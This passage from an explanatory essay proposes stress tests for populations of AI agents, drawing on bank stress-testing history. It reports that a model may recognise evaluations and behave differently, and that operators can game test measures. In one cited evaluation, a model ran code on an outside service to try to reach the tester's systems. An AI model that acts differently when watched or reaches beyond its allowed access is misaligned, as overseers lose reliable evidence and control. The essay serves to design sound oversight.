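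A safety margin reduces false passes. The table compares three rules for a hurdle of $20 million in losses and a test whose result has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of $2 million.

| True loss | Pass if one test shows $20 million or less | Pass if one test shows $16.7 million or less | Pass if four tests average $18.4 million or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 million (safe) | 99% | 80% | Over 99% |
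| $18 million (safe) | 84% | 26% | 66% |
| $21 million (unsafe) | 31% | 2% | 0.5% |

Without a margin, almost a third of populations that lose $21 million would pass. Adding a margin but running only one test would fail three quarters of populations that lose $18 million. Running four tests reduces both errors, but only if the tester averages the results. If the operator could instead keep the best of three results, a population that loses $21 million would have a 67% chance of passing without a margin.

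The Federal Reserve proposed averaging each bank's stress test results over two years. Adriana Kugler, then a governor, voted in favor but warned that averaging would bring in outdated information, according to American Banker's *Fed proposes averaging stress test results over 2 years*. Her objection is stronger for agents, because last year's result may come from a model that the operator no longer uses. A tester should therefore average only repeated tests of the same version.

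How large the margin should be depends on which error costs more. Failing the population is the cheaper choice on average if

probability that it is unsafe > cost of a false fail ÷ (cost of a false fail + cost of a false pass).

If a false fail costs $10 million in lost work and a false pass costs $190 million in damage, the tester should fail any population with more than a 5% chance of being unsafe. For agents that draft memos, a false pass might cost only $2 million, which would raise the cutoff to 83%. The tester can't estimate the chance that a population is unsafe from the test result alone, because it also depends on how common unsafe populations are. Operators shouldn't choose the cutoff themselves, because they pay for false fails while outsiders pay for many of the false passes.

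### Agents that recognize a test

More trials don't help if the agents behave differently in tests than in real use. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), AISI reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended.

The finding does not show that the model behaved better because of its suspicion, or that it can tell a test from real work. It might raise the same possibility during ordinary tasks, and if it did so in 95% of them, its suspicion would be almost no evidence that it was being tested. The figure comes from one model in one kind of evaluation, and a simulated market with thousands of agents may look more or less realistic than that evaluation.

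A clean result is harder to interpret when agents suspect they are being tested. Suppose 1,000 independent runs are all clean and the agents voice no suspicion in 40 of them. If suspicion affects behavior, only those 40 runs are good evidence about real work, and they support an upper bound of 7% on the failure rate, rather than 0.3%. Some agents in those 40 runs may also have suspected a test without writing it down.

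A tester could make the simulation more realistic, or tell some agents that they are in a test and others that they are not, and compare their behavior. A large difference would be a warning, but finding none would be only mildly reassuring, because agents may not believe what the tester tells them. Testers therefore also need evidence from real operation. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews, treats audits before deployment as one part of oversight, alongside monitoring during use and investigating incidents. An operator could plant harmless faults in live work, such as an invoice from a supplier that doesn't exist, with a separate system ready to stop the payment.

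### Improving one measure by worsening another

Firms can also change their agents to suit the test. An operator whose staff can review 1,500 tasks an hour might miss the pass mark for queues because its agents hand over 5,000 an hour under stress. If the operator tells the agents to ask for help only when they are very unsure, handovers might fall to 1,000 an hour and the queue would disappear. But unauthorized actions might rise from 20 an hour to 400, because the agents now guess when they used to ask.

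Each measure therefore needs a companion that gets worse when a firm takes the easy route.

| Measure that improves | The easy route | Companion measure that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Handovers to humans | Telling agents to proceed when unsure | Unauthorized actions and missed handovers |
| Review queue | Rushing the reviewers | Share of planted errors that reviewers catch |
| Recovery time | Restarting before fixing the fault | Faults that return within 24 hours |
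| Spread of failures | Cutting agents off from each other | Ordinary tasks completed correctly |
| Unauthorized actions per action | Adding harmless steps | Unauthorized actions per task |
| Operator's losses | Shifting losses to customers or other firms | Losses of outsiders |

The tester has to measure unauthorized actions and queues in the same runs. Otherwise a firm could pass both tests by submitting cautious agents for the first and bold ones for the second, with settings it never uses together. Recording the exact model, instructions, tools and permissions at the start of the test prevents this.

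A firm can let one measure worsen to improve another without gaming the test. If its agents used to ask for help far too often, for example, it may reasonably accept a few more small mistakes in return for fewer requests, as long as it still meets both pass marks. The tester should be most suspicious when a measure improves sharply just before a test and nobody can explain why.

### Banks that passed and then failed

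Bank stress tests have produced false passes. In July 2010, Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland both cleared the 6% capital hurdle in the EU's test. In late November, Ireland agreed to an €85 billion international rescue, partly to support its banks. The test measured capital after two years of assumed losses, but the banks were also losing deposits and other funding, which it didn't directly test. The test was also too optimistic about their loans. In March 2011, a harsher test by Ireland's central bank found that four banks needed another €24 billion of capital.

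Dexia, a French-Belgian bank, did even better in the EU's 2011 test. Its core Tier 1 ratio in the adverse scenario was 10.4%, more than twice the 5% hurdle. Three months later, governments had to break it up. Dexia had financed long-term assets with short-term borrowing, and lenders stopped renewing the loans. It also had to hand over large amounts of cash as collateral on contracts that had lost value. A higher capital hurdle would probably not have caught the problem, because Dexia ran out of cash before its recorded losses used up its capital.

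The test of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the companies that guarantee a large share of US mortgages, had a different flaw. Its hurdle measured the right thing, but its model underestimated losses. Both companies passed their regulator's capital test in early 2008, and the government took control of them that September. Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, found that the regulator had never updated the model's equations or parameters, although mortgage lending had changed greatly. The scenario's fall in house prices was also too mild.

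Someone testing AI agents could repeat either mistake. A population with small financial losses might still depend on a supplier that can cut off its model overnight, as Dexia depended on its lenders. A test built around the attacks of 2026 could be as outdated by 2028 as the mortgage model was by 2008.

Supervisors answer that a test can be useful even if some banks pass and then fail. In *Statement on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, Cook (2026) credits stress testing with making large US banks more resilient since 2009 and with letting supervisors point out potential vulnerabilities long before they become serious. Cook is a Federal Reserve governor defending her own institution's program, but banks did raise tens of billions in new capital around the 2009 and 2014 tests. The 2011 EU test also gave investors details of each bank's government bond holdings, so they could apply harsher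 assumptions than the regulators had. Cook's colleague Michael Barr recalls in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025) that the 2009 test was meant to reverse a loss of confidence in the banks.

The false passes are also easier to see than the successes, because nobody can identify a bank that would have failed without a test. These three cases show that a pass isn't a guarantee, but they can't establish how often a pass is wrong.

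When everyone passes a stress test, the pass rate alone can't show whether the participants were strong or the test was easy. In 2026, all 32 US banks in the Federal Reserve's stress test passed, with the smallest fall in their combined capital since the Federal Reserve reformed the test in 2020, according to *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026). Vigna (2026), in *Stress testing the stress tests*, asks whether the tests are stressful enough.

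A tester of AI agents, unlike a bank supervisor, can build a population that ought to fail. The tester could copy the real population, remove a safeguard or plant a known weakness, and include the copy in the test without telling the staff who score it. If 20 independently weakened copies all fail, the false-pass rate for weaknesses of that kind is below about 14%, with 95% confidence. If several pass, the test is too easy, whatever the real populations score.

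A pass can also lead to changes in what was tested. Shortly after the 2026 results, JPMorgan Chase said it intended to buy back another $50 billion of its shares (Sweet, 2026, *All 32 of the nation's biggest banks*). Buybacks reduce a bank's capital, although it must still meet its capital requirements afterwards. An operator might similarly respond to a pass by doubling its agents' spending limits, and the result would then describe the population as it was before the change.

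Srivastava deals with this by recording which components each piece of evidence depends on. A major model update can invalidate a test of the agents' behavior but leave a test of the payment system's limits intact. He acknowledges his rules don't handle a long series of small changes. A regulator could fill that gap with an expiry date, after which the operator has to repeat the whole test.

### The lawsuit over undisclosed models

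An accurate result may still not survive a legal challenge. The lawsuit that US banking groups filed in December 2024 shows what firms may demand of a test that restricts their business. The Bank Policy Institute (2024), an industry group, and four other associations objected that the Federal Reserve kept the details of its stress test models secret and changed the tests each year without asking for comments. They did not oppose stress testing or its use to set capital requirements.

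The groups argued that US law on rulemaking requires the Federal Reserve to publish the models and scenarios and invite comments, because they determine binding requirements. They also argued that secret standards deny banks the fair notice that the Constitution guarantees. Finally, they said that when the Federal Reserve set up the current system in 2019 and 2020, it failed to give reasoned answers to banks that had raised these points.

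In 2019, the Federal Reserve had defended keeping the models secret by arguing that banks could use them to change their results "without actually changing the risks they face". The groups replied that supervisors could police such behavior, and that a model banks can game is a weak one that outside experts could help to fix.

That reply is fairly persuasive for banks but weaker for AI agents, because a bank needs time to rearrange a loan portfolio, while an operator could train its agents on a published scenario within days. The agents might then pass that scenario but fail a slightly different one.

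The Federal Reserve announced in December 2024 that it would change the test, and in October 2025 it asked for comments on its models, its framework for designing scenarios and the 2026 scenarios (Federal Reserve, 2025). Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, accepted much of the criticism. She complained of limited transparency, unreasonable swings in results and "the absence of any meaningful appeals process", according to the ABA Banking Journal (2025).

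Barr voted against the changes. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025), he predicted that disclosure would lead to gaming and "illusory comfort" about the banks' resilience. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* (Barr, 2026), he called the February 2026 freeze on capital buffers the stagnation he had expected. The Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac test supports his concern that a model can become outdated. But a regulator can publish a model and still revise it every year if it keeps the comment period short.

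The court did not have to decide between these views. The groups asked for a ruling in March 2025, and the court paused the case that May while the Federal Reserve worked on its new rules, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Bank Policy Institute v. Federal Reserve*. The Federal Reserve approved the final rules in September 2026. On December 5, the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN reported in *美联储压力测试透明度提升 银行资本规划空间扩大* (2026) that the groups had decided to withdraw the suit. They were satisfied that the Federal Reserve now discloses the models' equations, variables and coefficients before each test, though they still want it to change how it projects fee income.

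The case therefore appears to have ended without a ruling on whether a regulator may use secret models. An agent supervisor with legal powers in the US would take a risk by relying on them. A voluntary test with no legal consequences would be easier to defend in court but would give operators less reason to improve.

### What an agent supervisor would publish

The Federal Reserve's *Dodd-Frank Act Stress Tests 2026* provides a template. It lists proposed and final scenarios, the underlying data, documents on the models and a review of the comments received. An agent supervisor could publish most of the equivalent material before a test:

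- the definition of each measure, including what counts as an affected agent or an unauthorized action
- each hurdle, the reason for it and the margin for error
- the number of runs, the assumed correlation and the estimated rates of false passes and false fails
- the software that counts failures
- the types of shock, with the range of severity for each.

The supervisor could keep the specific shock secret until the test is over. For example, operators might know that a supplier's data will be corrupted, but not which supplier, when or how. The supervisor could draw these details at random from the published ranges, so that no one could accuse it of choosing a shock to harm a particular firm. Afterwards it should release the details and the raw counts, and make a new draw for the next test. Operators would then have fair notice of the standard without being able to memorize the test.

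### Checking the test against real incidents

A supervisor also has to show that its results predict something. Bank regulators already require this for models of trading risk. Under the Basel Committee's 1996 rules, a bank compares 250 days of trading results with the daily loss that, according to its model, should be exceeded only 1% of the time. If the model is correct, losses should exceed that level on two or three days. If they exceed it on ten or more, supervisors presume that the model is wrong.

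The same method can work for agents. If 100 populations pass a test that is supposed to limit the chance of a serious incident to 1% a year, the supervisor should expect about one incident a year. Even if the test worked as intended, three or more would happen by luck in about 8% of years, so they would justify a closer look. Five or more would happen in fewer than 0.5% of years, so the supervisor should then conclude that the test is too lenient. These figures assume that incidents are independent. If one bad update caused all five, they are closer to a single piece of evidence.

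The supervisor can learn more from each incident by recreating it. After the Hugging Face attack, for example, the supervisor could simulate a supposedly isolated population with a shared message board within reach and check whether the population fails the test. If the population passes, the test has missed a kind of failure that has already happened.

False fails are harder to find this way, because a population that the supervisor shuts down can't have incidents. The supervisor could get some evidence by letting populations that narrowly fail continue with low spending limits. If they have no more incidents than similarly restricted populations that passed, the test may be too strict or may measure the wrong thing. Operators must also be required to report their incidents, because otherwise the operators that hide the most incidents would appear to confirm the test.

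### Appeals

An appeal can correct a mistake about one firm without changing the test for everyone. The Federal Reserve has lowered Morgan Stanley's stress capital buffer. Barr supported the decision and said he looked forward to the Fed also adjusting requirements that are too low, according to American Banker's *Fed lowers Morgan Stanley's stress capital requirement*.

His remark points to a bias in any appeals process. Firms appeal against false fails but never against false passes, so even fair decisions would make the system more lenient overall. An agent supervisor could offset this by rechecking a random sample of passes and by letting affected outsiders, such as customers or a platform's other users, challenge a result.

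An operator should be able to appeal if the tester counted wrongly, tested the wrong version or made an error in the simulation. In one AISI evaluation, a setup mistake made a cybersecurity task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems (AISI). An operator could fairly argue that failures in an impossible task shouldn't count toward a failure rate for ordinary work. But the action still happened, so if it breached a hard limit, the breach should still count.

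A single firm should not be able to appeal the value of the hurdle. Operators can contest it when the supervisor asks for comments, before anyone knows who will fail.

Someone other than the tester should decide the appeal. Srivastava similarly requires that, where the possible harm is serious, the person who authorizes a system is neither the one who evaluated it nor the one who profits from it. He also allows exceptions only with a written reason, a named approver and an expiry date. An exception doesn't change the evidence, so a firm allowed to keep running its agents for three months would still have a failed test on its record. If the appeal leads to a new test, the supervisor should draw a new shock and publish both results.
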